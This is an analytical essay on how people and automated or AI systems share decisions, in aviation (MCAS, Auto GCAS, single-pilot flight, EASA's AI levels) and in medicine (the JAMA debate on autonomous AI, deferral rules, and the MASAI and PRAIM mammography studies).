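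FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) amended section 25.1309 and related rules, but it mainly addresses failures that nobody notices until a second one occurs. The NTSB recommendations it lists as addressed date from 1999, 2002 and 2014. The guidance issued with it, FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, is more relevant. A manufacturer may still use the crew's response to reduce the severity of a failure, but not "in lieu of appropriate system design", and should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. A manufacturer who did this for MCAS would have had to work out where the stabiliser would be after ten seconds as well as after four. But this is guidance on how to comply, so its effect depends on how firmly the FAA applies it.

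### Automatic recovery in the F-16

Another response to unreliable human reactions is to let the machine act when the person doesn't, as the US Air Force did with fighter aircraft. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, three-quarters of F-16 fatalities happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. A warning to pull up can help a distracted pilot, but not one who has lost consciousness in a hard turn.

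The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up without waiting for the pilot. Air Combat Command says the system should activate only when needed to prevent a crash. According to Defence Blog, it therefore waits until the last moment, and the pilot can override it.

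The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014. Within four months it had saved two pilots, one of them during a steep attack on a ground target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Pilots outnumber aircraft because some F-16s carry two people.

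These counts are good evidence that the system saves lives. Since it activates only when there is almost no time left, few of the pilots could have recovered by themselves. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes is harder to assess, because a list of successes doesn't include the crashes it failed to prevent or the times it activated unnecessarily.

Both MCAS and Auto GCAS move the controls without a command from the pilot, but MCAS needed the pilot to respond quickly when it was wrong, while Auto GCAS takes over when the pilot has failed to respond. Auto GCAS's decision is also unusually easy, because a pilot almost never wants to hit the ground and a flight-path calculation can establish with near certainty that a crash is coming. This is close to the exception in the no-free-lunch theorem, where one party makes the decisions and the other intervenes only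 when it is certain. Diagnoses suggested by an AI are rarely that certain.

### Flying with one pilot

Automation could also replace one of the two pilots. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). A more radical proposal is to put only one pilot on board for the whole flight. EASA commissioned a study of whether these proposals could be as safe as current two-pilot flights. Since two-pilot crews already use a great deal of automation, the study compares human-machine teams with each other.

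AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports the study's conclusion that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. The lone pilot might become ill, tired or drowsy, and would have nobody to cross-check their actions. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that current technology could not adequately reduce these risks, even if both pilots were at the controls for take-off and landing.

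The headline goes too far, since the study did not show that one pilot is less safe. The study left the burden of proof with those who want the change, and that burden is hard to meet because airline accidents are so rare. Suppose two-pilot flights have one fatal accident in five million. To show with 95% confidence that single-pilot flights are no worse, an airline would need about 15 million of them without a fatal accident. Regulators can't wait for that evidence, and collecting it would expose passengers to the risk in question. They have to rely on simulators and on analysing each hazard separately, but a second pilot may be most useful in hazards that few simulator sessions include.

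### Europe's levels of AI in aviation

Most of the systems described so far follow rules that engineers wrote. For systems based on machine learning, EASA has defined three levels according to how much the human does.

| Level | EASA's term | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistance | The AI supports a person who decides |
| 2 | Human-AI teaming | The AI can decide and act under a person's oversight |
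| 3 | Advanced automation | The person is remote or absent |

Level 2 is divided into cooperation, where the AI carries out tasks to help the person reach their own goal, and collaboration, where the two work towards a shared goal and can adjust who does what. EASA's "team" therefore covers more than a person who reads an AI's advice and makes the final decision.

EASA published guidance on the first two levels as Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI. A manufacturer has to provide evidence of how the AI was trained and tested, and explanations that users can understand. For teaming, the paper adds human-factors objectives. For example, the AI should help maintain a shared picture of the situation with the crew, ask them to confirm certain decisions, and tolerate their mistakes. As with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a system could meet all of these objectives and still lead crews to worse decisions,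 so manufacturers would also need to test how well crews perform with it, including when the AI is wrong.

EASA is turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025, it opened a three-month consultation on its first proposal, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this framework to particular areas of aviation. A draft Issue 3 of the concept paper extends the technical guidance to Level 3, according to EASA.

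The rules respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which EASA has to build into its own rules because the Act mostly leaves aircraft to aviation law. These requirements could become stricter in practice, because manufacturers must already show under section 25.1302 that a crew can use its equipment safely. EASA expects the proposal to "maintain the current level of safety", which again makes current practice the baseline, although a manufacturer can't tell from that phrase alone how to measure it.

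In its 2024 roadmap on AI safety, the FAA prefers to introduce AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and to work within existing aviation rules where possible. It also distinguishes AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn in use, which is harder to certify because its behaviour can change after testing.

The FAA's roadmap warns against describing AI as if it were a person, and treats it as a tool for which people remain responsible. EASA's term "teaming" seems to imply the opposite, but the practical difference may be small, because neither label makes pilots respond to the AI correctly. MCAS was a tool in the FAA's sense, and its safety still depended on an untested assumption about how pilots would respond.

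## The argument for removing the human

EASA's study left the burden of proof with those who want to take a pilot out of the cockpit. For parts of medicine, a much-debated paper would put it on those who want to keep the doctor. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in *JAMA* in August, name five "cognitive" tasks at which they say language models already match or beat doctors: questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do such work without a doctor in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. Their case has four premises:

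1. AI alone does better than doctors at the task.
2. Where it does, a doctor who can overrule the AI makes the results worse than the AI's own.
3. Doctors can't be relied on to change this.
4. Accuracy on the task is what matters.

It follows that the AI should do the task alone. The paper is more a forecast than a recommendation, and it mostly leaves the last premise unstated. But the argument needs that premise to reach any conclusion about what a hospital should do.

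Two of the four authors stand to profit if their argument is right. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Prasad, an oncologist who thinks the central claim is plausible, answers that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. That may be so. The financial interest is a reason to check which studies the four authors relied on and which they set aside, but it doesn't refute their argument.

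They make an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). But in radiology, as elsewhere, whether AI is better has to be settled task by task. In the Twilt study, the AI ranked prostate patients better than unaided radiologists did. ChestLink, an AI certified in Europe to work without a doctor, reports normal chest X-rays. Bagci's *Beyond autonomy* (2026) says it clears 36.4% of normal scans with a sensitivity of 99.9%. Bagci opposes autonomous AI as a general goal but accepts it for low-risk, high-volume sorting of this kind.

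### Whether AI beats doctors at the task

The table gives some of the results that Emanuel and colleagues cite, as reported in *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (Medical Economics, epocrates and Physicians Practice, 2026). AMIE is the Google system that interviewed patient actors by text in Tu and colleagues' study.

| Measure | AI | Doctors | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the patient's complaint, rated favourably (AMIE) | 97% | 50% | 159 simulated consultations |
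| Appropriate treatment (AMIE) | 90% | 37% | 159 simulated consultations |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (OpenAI's o3) | 60% | 15.9% | 377 complex written cases, 302 for the doctors |
| Recommendation rated optimal (Cedars-Sinai) | 77.1% | 67.1% | 461 real visits |
| Median time to the right insulin dose | 15 days | over 56 days | Real patients with diabetes |

Emanuel and colleagues argue that these large gaps understate what AI can do, because most of the studies predate reasoning models and many used an off-the-shelf model. But the doctors were sometimes at a disadvantage too. A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, and its tests cost 19.1% less, but those doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Doctors stumped by a rare disease normally look it up or refer the patient.

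John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association (AMA), objects that some of the studies were simulations without the blinding expected in good medical research. Emanuel answers that the JAMA paper forecasts the situation four years ahead, when AI will be much more advanced. Both remarks appear in IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *WIRED* report. The objection about blinding does not apply to all the research on AI diagnosis. Fortune (2026) describes a Harvard study in which two senior doctors compared diagnoses without knowing which came from the AI, and the AI still did better. The objection about simulation is harder to answer, because the JAMA paper itself says that only a few studies took place in real clinics.

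Simulated cases matter mainly because somebody has already collected the facts in them. Robert Wachter, who proposed the licence for clinical AI with Bergman and Emanuel, accepts that AI will often beat doctors when it receives a curated set of facts. He doubted that it could get those facts from patients, and cited the study by Bean and colleagues, in which UK adults using a chatbot did far worse than the chatbot alone. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) that those participants were not ill but were passing on somebody else's symptoms. A participant who had read about the worst headache of someone's life might type "bad headache".

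That is a fair criticism of what went wrong when people described the symptoms, but it doesn't explain why many users in the same study later failed to name a relevant condition that the chatbot had mentioned. An AI that orders the test or writes the prescription itself would avoid much of this problem, so the study is stronger evidence against chatbots as advisers to patients than against autonomous care.

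The most relevant evidence is the Cedars-Sinai study by Zeltzer and colleagues. In a virtual urgent-care service, an AI questioned real patients in a structured chat and drafted recommendations. Doctors then saw the patients and made their own decisions with the draft available. Emanuel and Baker-Butler conclude that the AI beat doctors who had its help. But Zeltzer and colleagues did not know whether the doctors had looked at the draft. If many hadn't, the doctors' score of 67.1% is closer to a score for unaided doctors than for a team. The study also covered only visits in which the AI was confident enough to make a recommendation, and the reviewers who rated the recommendations knew which were the AI's.

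The claim that AI is better is well supported for written cases and has some support for simple complaints in real patients. For a whole consultation with a patient who has several illnesses and a muddled history, it is still a forecast, though a reasonable one given how fast the models have improved.

### Whether a doctor makes the results worse

Human-AI teams tend to do worse than AI alone when the AI is better than the humans. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams fell well short of the AI in such experiments, and the same happened in all four of the clinical data sets of Campagner and colleagues in which the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel explains that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one.

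The arithmetic supports him at that level of accuracy. A doctor who catches half of such an AI's errors does net harm if they override more than about one in 2,000 of its correct answers, and few people override so rarely. But if the AI is right 77% of the time, about the share of AI recommendations that reviewers rated optimal at Cedars-Sinai, the same doctor could override nearly 15% of its correct answers before doing net harm.

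The other evidence is weaker than Emanuel and colleagues suggest. They quote a review of 52 clinical studies as finding that teams "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better of the two. But a team that fails to outperform the AI may have matched it. In the GPT-4 trial on treatment decisions, assisted doctors scored within a point of the model, and in the trial by Everett and colleagues neither team differed significantly from the AI. Both trials could have missed a moderate gap, but they don't show that adding doctors made performance worse than the AI's alone. The *JAMA* paper relies instead on the earlier GPT-4 trial, where the gap was widest.

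The authors also treat old evidence inconsistently. According to epocrates, they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the 106 experiments they cite as evidence that human reviewers do harm come from papers published before July 2023, and many of those tested systems much simpler than ChatGPT. If old models are a reason to discount the meta-analysis, they are also a reason to discount these experiments.

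A reader commenting on Prasad's post also argues that when an expert has already assembled a complete and accurate written case, the doctor has no facts to add or correct. In a clinic, the doctor may be the only one checking whether the record is true. The commenter describes a live record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate-cancer screening. In terms of Amin and colleagues' model, a written case removes the doctor's private evidence, the main thing that could keep a team ahead of a strong AI. The argument assumes that the doctor does check, but a hurried doctor may copy the record as readily as software does.

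### Human-computer teams in chess

Emanuel and colleagues suggest that medicine might follow the same course as chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005. By 2017, computers alone had surpassed the best human-computer teams.

Those dates are hard to reconcile with the claim that a person makes things worse once the machine is better. In 2005, an online tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Teams beat the strongest machines, and the winners were two amateurs with three computers. They were much weaker players than the grandmasters they defeated but very good at using the software. So for a period, possibly several years, computers played chess better than people, and teams played better than computers. That period did end, which supports the claim, but exactly when is uncertain because few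 organised contests matched the best teams against the best programs.

Medicine could have a similar period, but we can't infer much from chess about how long it would last. A chess player and a computer both see the whole board, while a doctor can notice things an AI might miss, such as how a patient's abdomen feels or that the patient's daughter is answering all the questions. Chess players also agree on the goal and learn the result within hours, so a program can play itself millions of times and find out each time whether it won. Medical outcomes may take years to appear, and a patient who gets better might have done so anyway.

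The commenter on Prasad's post generalises this, arguing that AI succeeds where a computer can easily check its answers, as with a chess move or a mathematical proof, and struggles where only an expert can. This is a good reason to expect slower progress in medicine than in chess. But AI has improved quickly at diagnosis without an easy way to check its answers, so the commenter goes too far in saying that greater scale can't help. Better records and sensors would also give AI some of the evidence that only the doctor has now.

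### Whether doctors can change

The argument includes two reasons for pessimism about doctors working with AI. About 75% of studies on the subject found algorithm aversion, which was strongest among highly trained experts. Doctors who use AI may also lose the skill they need to supervise it, as endoscopists appear to have done after working with AI-assisted colonoscopy.

Training has not solved the problem. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, in which all 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Half had access to accurate AI suggestions on six written cases. For the other half, three of the suggestions contained planted errors, such as a diagnosis of motor neurone disease supported by a test result the doctors had not been given. The first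 group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%. Because every doctor took the course, the trial can't show how much it helped.

Results like this show that a doctor is a poor safeguard, but they do not show that the AI should work alone. On the three cases with planted errors, an AI without a doctor would have been wrong every time. A team can do worse than its AI only if the doctor rejects good advice. The evidence on that mistake does favour Emanuel and colleagues, because the kidney specialists who saw GPT-5's correct suggestion still kept their own wrong answer more than half the time.

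How people perform under one way of working with AI doesn't settle how they would perform under another. In the knee and ECG experiments by Cabitza and colleagues, readers who answered first did worse than the AI, while those who saw its answer from the start did better than the AI. Advocates of removing the human would need to show that every practical arrangement fails, and they have not done so. But a hospital can't defend its present workflow by saying that a better one might exist. Until someone has tested an arrangement and found that it works for the task, pessimism about that hospital's doctors is reasonable.

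Incentives are also part of the problem. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst after an AI has flagged it as probable cancer. A specialist who overrules the AI has to document and justify the decision, and may be liable if the AI was right. If the specialist accepts the AI's answer, the patient faces further procedures they probably don't need. Legislators and hospitals can change the liability and paperwork rules that influence this choice.

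The loss of skill makes doctors worse supervisors, but handing the whole task to AI would presumably erode their skill faster, because they would stop practising it. Emanuel concedes to Southwick that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers down. A fair comparison between AI alone and a team should therefore include the cost of paying those doctors to keep practising work that the AI normally does.

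### Reasons other than accuracy

Suppose that an AI really is more accurate than any available team. There could still be reasons to keep a doctor.

One objection to removing the human is that average accuracy counts all errors alike. In *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, Basu (2026) argues that AI triage can be good at spotting someone at risk of a heart attack and still fail a woman who says only that she feels "just off". Patients who describe their symptoms this vaguely are sometimes seriously ill. Doctors miss such patients too, so testing this objection requires comparing how often AI and doctors make serious errors, and the existing studies are too small for that. Even if none of the 461 Cedars-Sinai recommendations had been disastrous, the true rate could still be six or seven in 1,000.

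One AI can also make the same mistake everywhere. If 500 patients take a dangerous combination of drugs and each doctor overlooks it a fifth of the time, independently of the others, they miss 100 patients, and a second opinion cuts that to 20. An AI that always overlooks this combination misses all 500, even when asked again. It could do this and still be more accurate than doctors overall. The developer can correct a shared error for everyone at once, which isn't possible with doctors' errors. Adding a doctor helps only if the doctor notices the error. In the fetal ultrasound study, physicians using the same AI followed about three-quarters of its errors, so errors can spread through teams as well.

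Accuracy can also be measured only where there is a right answer. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two American physicians, argue that treatment choices often have none, because they involve deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports their view that the doctor's lasting role is accountability, or "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty". They think a doctor who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

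The point about values is sound, and it counts against measuring treatment decisions by agreement with a guideline. But it is up to the patient to accept the risks, and a patient could in principle weigh them with an AI's help. Whether having a stake improves a doctor's decisions is an empirical question, and fear of blame can also lead doctors to order tests that patients don't need. Parsons and Rodman themselves treat ownership as real only if the doctor still reasons about the decision, so their argument doesn't support having a doctor sign whatever the AI produces.

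Legal responsibility is a weaker reason to keep a doctor involved. Physicians Practice notes that nobody has settled how the practice, the doctor and the vendor would share the blame for an AI's misdiagnosis. That uncertainty is a good reason to delay, but lawmakers could make the vendor liable. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop already shifts responsibility from developers to doctors, who can't reliably catch the errors they are held responsible for.

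The principle of consent supports letting patients choose between a doctor and an AI. *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) reports that the American College of Physicians cites a survey in which nearly 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI. Those respondents were objecting to a doctor working with AI, though the result is sometimes read as support for keeping the doctor in charge. A patient who has seen the error rates and prefers the AI has as strong a claim to be heard as one who prefers a doctor.

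Finally, a doctor may do useful things that nobody has listed. Wachter compares doctors to a hotel doorman. A consultant who thinks the doorman only opens the door will replace him with an automatic door, and the hotel will then discover that he also hailed taxis and kept an eye on who came in. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and 15% to 35% of older people living at home receive drugs considered inappropriate for them. These figures show that the present standard of care is poor, but the reply depends on whether a doctor working with an AI would do worse than the AI alone, which they don't show.

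Prasad's better answer to Wachter is that the human part of care need not come from the person who makes the diagnosis. A nurse chosen for kindness might comfort a dying patient better than a hurried oncologist. If he is right, patients need a person with them, but that person doesn't need the power to overrule the AI.

### The rule that AI should only support doctors

The medical associations take the opposite view. ACP (2024) holds that AI should not replace doctors' decision-making, and the ACP's 2026 position paper says that AI can't be accountable to patients or form a therapeutic relationship with them. In June 2026, the AMA adopted policies saying that AI should be an assistive tool and never make decisions autonomously. Whyte told Axios, in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that doctors have to be in the loop because medicine is more than performing a diagnostic test.

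These bodies also have an interest, since they represent the people whose work is in question. The logical weakness of their rule that AI must never decide is that no trial result could count against it, because it applies however well the AI performs. The *JAMA* argument doesn't share this weakness, since Emanuel and colleagues make a prediction that trials could refute.

A rule requiring human review is easiest to defend where accuracy isn't the main concern. The AMA opposes letting insurers use AI in place of a doctor's review when they refuse to pay for treatment. An insurer saves money by refusing, so a patient has reason to want an independent person involved even if the software is accurate.

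Keeping a doctor involved is hardest to defend where the team does worse than the AI alone. Suppose that in 1,000 patients the AI alone makes 40 errors, eight of them serious, and the team makes 60. Keeping the doctor adds 20 errors. If a serious error counts ten times as much as an ordinary one, the AI's weighted total is 112, and the team's is lower only if it makes five serious errors or fewer. The associations would need evidence that doctors prevent at least three of the eight. A trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. That is large for a study of diagnosis but small compared with the number of patients a national health system sees in a day.

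Other findings could also justify the rule. Patients who see a doctor might follow their treatment more faithfully and end up healthier, even if the diagnosis is slightly less accurate. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji asks for trials that measure such outcomes, because the quality-improvement movement in medicine learned over decades that better process scores don't always mean better care. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which AI improved the clinicians' notes and plans but didn't reduce treatment failures. He directs the warning at Emanuel and colleagues, but it applies equally to anyone who assumes that a doctor's involvement improves outcomes.

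The AMA's framework *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) leaves some room for removing the human. It says doctors should help define "where human oversight remains essential", which implies that it isn't essential everywhere. The passage fits poorly with the policy adopted two months earlier.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, offer a way to decide case by case whether to remove the human. They define five levels of autonomy, from giving information to managing a patient's care adaptively, and assign a level to each action in a specific workflow rather than to a whole product. A hospital could therefore let an AI renew blood-pressure tablets unsupervised but require a doctor to approve the first prescription. The important boundary is between AI that prepares an action for a person to approve and AI that carries it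 out without case-by-case approval. Utah's refill chatbot will cross it when doctors stop reviewing every renewal. Before crossing it, a developer would need evidence from where the AI will be used, and the permission would lapse if the conditions for it were no longer met. Liu and Liu acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the scheme is workable or improves care.

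## Redesigning how human and AI share the work

In most of the studies described so far, a person saw the AI's output and then made every decision. The argument for removing the human relies largely on how badly people do under that arrangement. But a hospital can also change which cases people get, what they see and whether their answer is final.

| Redesign | What the human sees | Who decides | Failure it addresses |
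|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Only the cases a rule sends them | The AI or the human, case by case | Wrong overrides |
| Sorting | The scan, often with the AI's score or marks | Radiologists | Attention wasted on normal scans |
| Late alert | The AI's warning, only after they have called a scan normal | Radiologists | Copying the AI, and missed cancers |
| Pooling | The case without the AI's answer | A formula | Anchoring on the AI |
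| Human as adviser | The case without the AI's answer | The AI, adjusted by a formula | Wrong overrides |

### Dividing the cases

Under deferral, a rule sends each case either to the AI or to a person. If the person doesn't see the AI's answer, they can't wrongly override it or count shared evidence twice. Deferral can outperform both the AI alone and the person alone if each is better on some recognisable group of cases. Suppose 200 of a hospital's 1,000 scans are unusual, for example because the patient has a metal implant.

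| Who reads the scans | Errors on 800 routine scans | Errors on 200 unusual scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 16 (2%) | 40 (20%) | 56 |
| Doctor alone | 40 (5%) | 20 (10%) | 60 |
| AI reads routine scans, doctor reads unusual ones | 16 | 20 | 36 |

The best rule gives each group to whoever has the lower error rate on it:

*Expected errors = 800 × 0.02 + 200 × 0.10 = 36*

The doctor is slightly worse than the AI overall, yet giving the doctor the right 200 scans cuts the total number of errors from 56 to 36. The size of this benefit depends on how accurately the rule separates unusual scans from routine ones. If 30% of the unusual scans stay with the AI and 10% of the routine ones go to the doctor, the total rises to about 44. If the doctor gets 200 scans chosen at random, the total is about 57, slightly worse than if the AI reads everything.

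CoDoC, a system that Google DeepMind released in 2023, learns such a rule from past cases. According to DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, it needs the AI's confidence that disease is present, the clinician's reading, and whether the patient had the disease. It doesn't use the image. From a few hundred cases, it learns at which confidence scores the AI is right more often than the clinician. It then accepts the AI's answer at those scores and sends the other cases to a clinician. Peng and colleagues showed that calibrated confidence alone can't replace this record of both the AI's and the clinician's performance.

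On a large set of old British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than common clinical workflows without missing any true positives. In simulations where the AI could act alone on some cases, clinicians had two-thirds fewer cases to read. DeepMind calls the work theoretical. No clinician worked under the rule, so the old readings, like those in the breast-screening simulations, can't show how it would change behaviour. A radiologist who receives only the scans that were hard for an AI might read them more carefully, or tire sooner.

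### What to automate and what to show

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method that allows for such changes in behaviour. The researchers tested it on fact-checking, where an AI based on GPT-4o estimated the probability that a statement was true. If the AI gives a probability of 80% and its estimates are calibrated, calling the statement true will be right 80% of the time. The researchers then measured how often people were right after seeing each probability. The method automates a case if the AI alone is more accurate at that probability than people who have seen it, and otherwise gives the case to a person.

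In the first experiment, 1,501 online participants judged 30 statements each. When the AI rated a statement at 50%, it did no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time because they could look things up. When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had followed it. The best policy was therefore to automate statements the AI rated below 33% or above 69% and give people the rest. A second experiment with 2,000 new participants tested this policy against others.

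| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI produced nearly all of the gain over the AI alone. Showing people the AI's estimate on the statements they judged added 0.2 points, which could be chance. The estimate was much more useful when people had to judge every statement, raising their accuracy by 3.4 points. A law that requires a person to make every decision therefore makes good assistance more important, but in this experiment it would have ruled out the two best policies.

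A statistical model that used both the AI's estimates and people's judgements reached 75.3%, so a better way of combining them could have added little. The participants' main mistake was overconfidence in their own information. Correcting it would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their underuse of the AI. In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, the 227 radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight but were not overconfident in their own. Training that helps one group may therefore do little for the other.

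The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, a limitation Amin and colleagues also point out. This assumption can fail if the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. If a blurred scan makes the AI's estimate uncertain, the scan will go to a radiologist who can't see it clearly either. In the fact-checking experiment, people's judgements and the AI's were only weakly correlated, and the method predicted the accuracy of most policies well. Its largest error was for people working without the AI's estimate, who were up to 2 points more accurate than predicted. A hospital would have to check the predictions again for a radiologist and an AI reading the same image.

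Better AI leaves less for people to do. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol with web access replaced GPT-4o. Alone, the new model classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5%, but its gain over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people decided every case with the model's help, accuracy would be 83.0%. These projections assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. The new model's true accuracy is probably higher than measured, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked came from a wrong or ambiguous answer key.

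### Separate roles in radiology

The case for dividing work between radiologists and AI comes partly from the experiment with 227 radiologists. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of the first version of the experiment's paper, which concluded that unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI can be corrected, it is best to assign cases to humans or to AI, "but rarely" to a human assisted by AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued that radiologists and AI should have separate roles.

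If radiologists and AI do separate work, radiologists no longer have to combine two opinions about the same image, which is where they went wrong. A hospital could divide the cases, with the AI reporting clearly normal chest X-rays and radiologists reading the rest. It could also divide the work within a case, for example by having software collect the patient's history and earlier scans and leaving the interpretation to the radiologist. The radiologist would then get useful information, like the clinical history in the experiment, without having to judge the AI's diagnosis.

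But when humans and AI handle separate cases, they can't correct each other's mistakes. In the studies of spinal X-rays and of fractures in children, radiologists or surgeons who saw the AI's answer did better than either they or the AI did alone. The argument for separate roles is therefore convincing for tasks where people have been shown to be bad at combining the AI's opinion with their own, but not for radiology in general.

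### The latest MASAI results

Sorting is a more cautious way to divide work, because radiologists can still read every scan. In the Swedish MASAI trial, only mammograms with the top AI score of 10 had a second reader. The higher detection rate reported earlier came from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants, in which, *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

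The final analysis covers 105,915 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of "interval cancers", which are cancers that appear after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. This number matters because finding more cancers at screening doesn't by itself prove a benefit, as some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The detection rates in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that AI reduced the reading workload by 44%.

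| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. It was designed to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, and it did, by a small margin.

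The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but does not by itself show a benefit to patients. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 participants in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The other 1.2 may be cancers that the next screening would have found at a later stage, in which case finding them earlier is a benefit, or cancers that would never have harmed anyone. The European position paper favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds would be better evidence.

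The sorting rule also depends on the version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with the newer version 2.1. The share of screen-detected cancers that received the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, but for interval cancers it stayed at about 45%. More than half of the interval cancers would therefore have had only one reader under MASAI's rule. Some may have been invisible at the time, and a second reader would not have found those.

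### The German PRAIM study

PRAIM was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the AI. The study counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used it.

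The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing while the radiologist read the scan and issued a "safety net" warning only if the radiologist called it normal. A warning at that point can catch an oversight without influencing the first reading. Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them. The researchers don't yet know how many of the rejected warnings were correct.

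Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. These figures are adjusted because some radiologists used the AI software for scans tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the difficult ones, which left fewer suspicious scans in the AI group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without it. The adjustment is reasonable and held up under several checks, but it protects against bias less well than randomisation would. About 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not invaded the surrounding tissue and may never do so.

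MASAI compared AI-supported screening by one or two radiologists with screening by two unaided radiologists. PRAIM compared pairs of radiologists, at least one of whom used AI, with unaided pairs. Neither study tested AI alone, probably because AI would then have decided whether real women needed further tests without a radiologist looking at their scans. Germany, where PRAIM took place, also requires two radiologists to read each mammogram. The studies can therefore show that adding AI improves screening, but not that radiologists with AI do better than AI alone.

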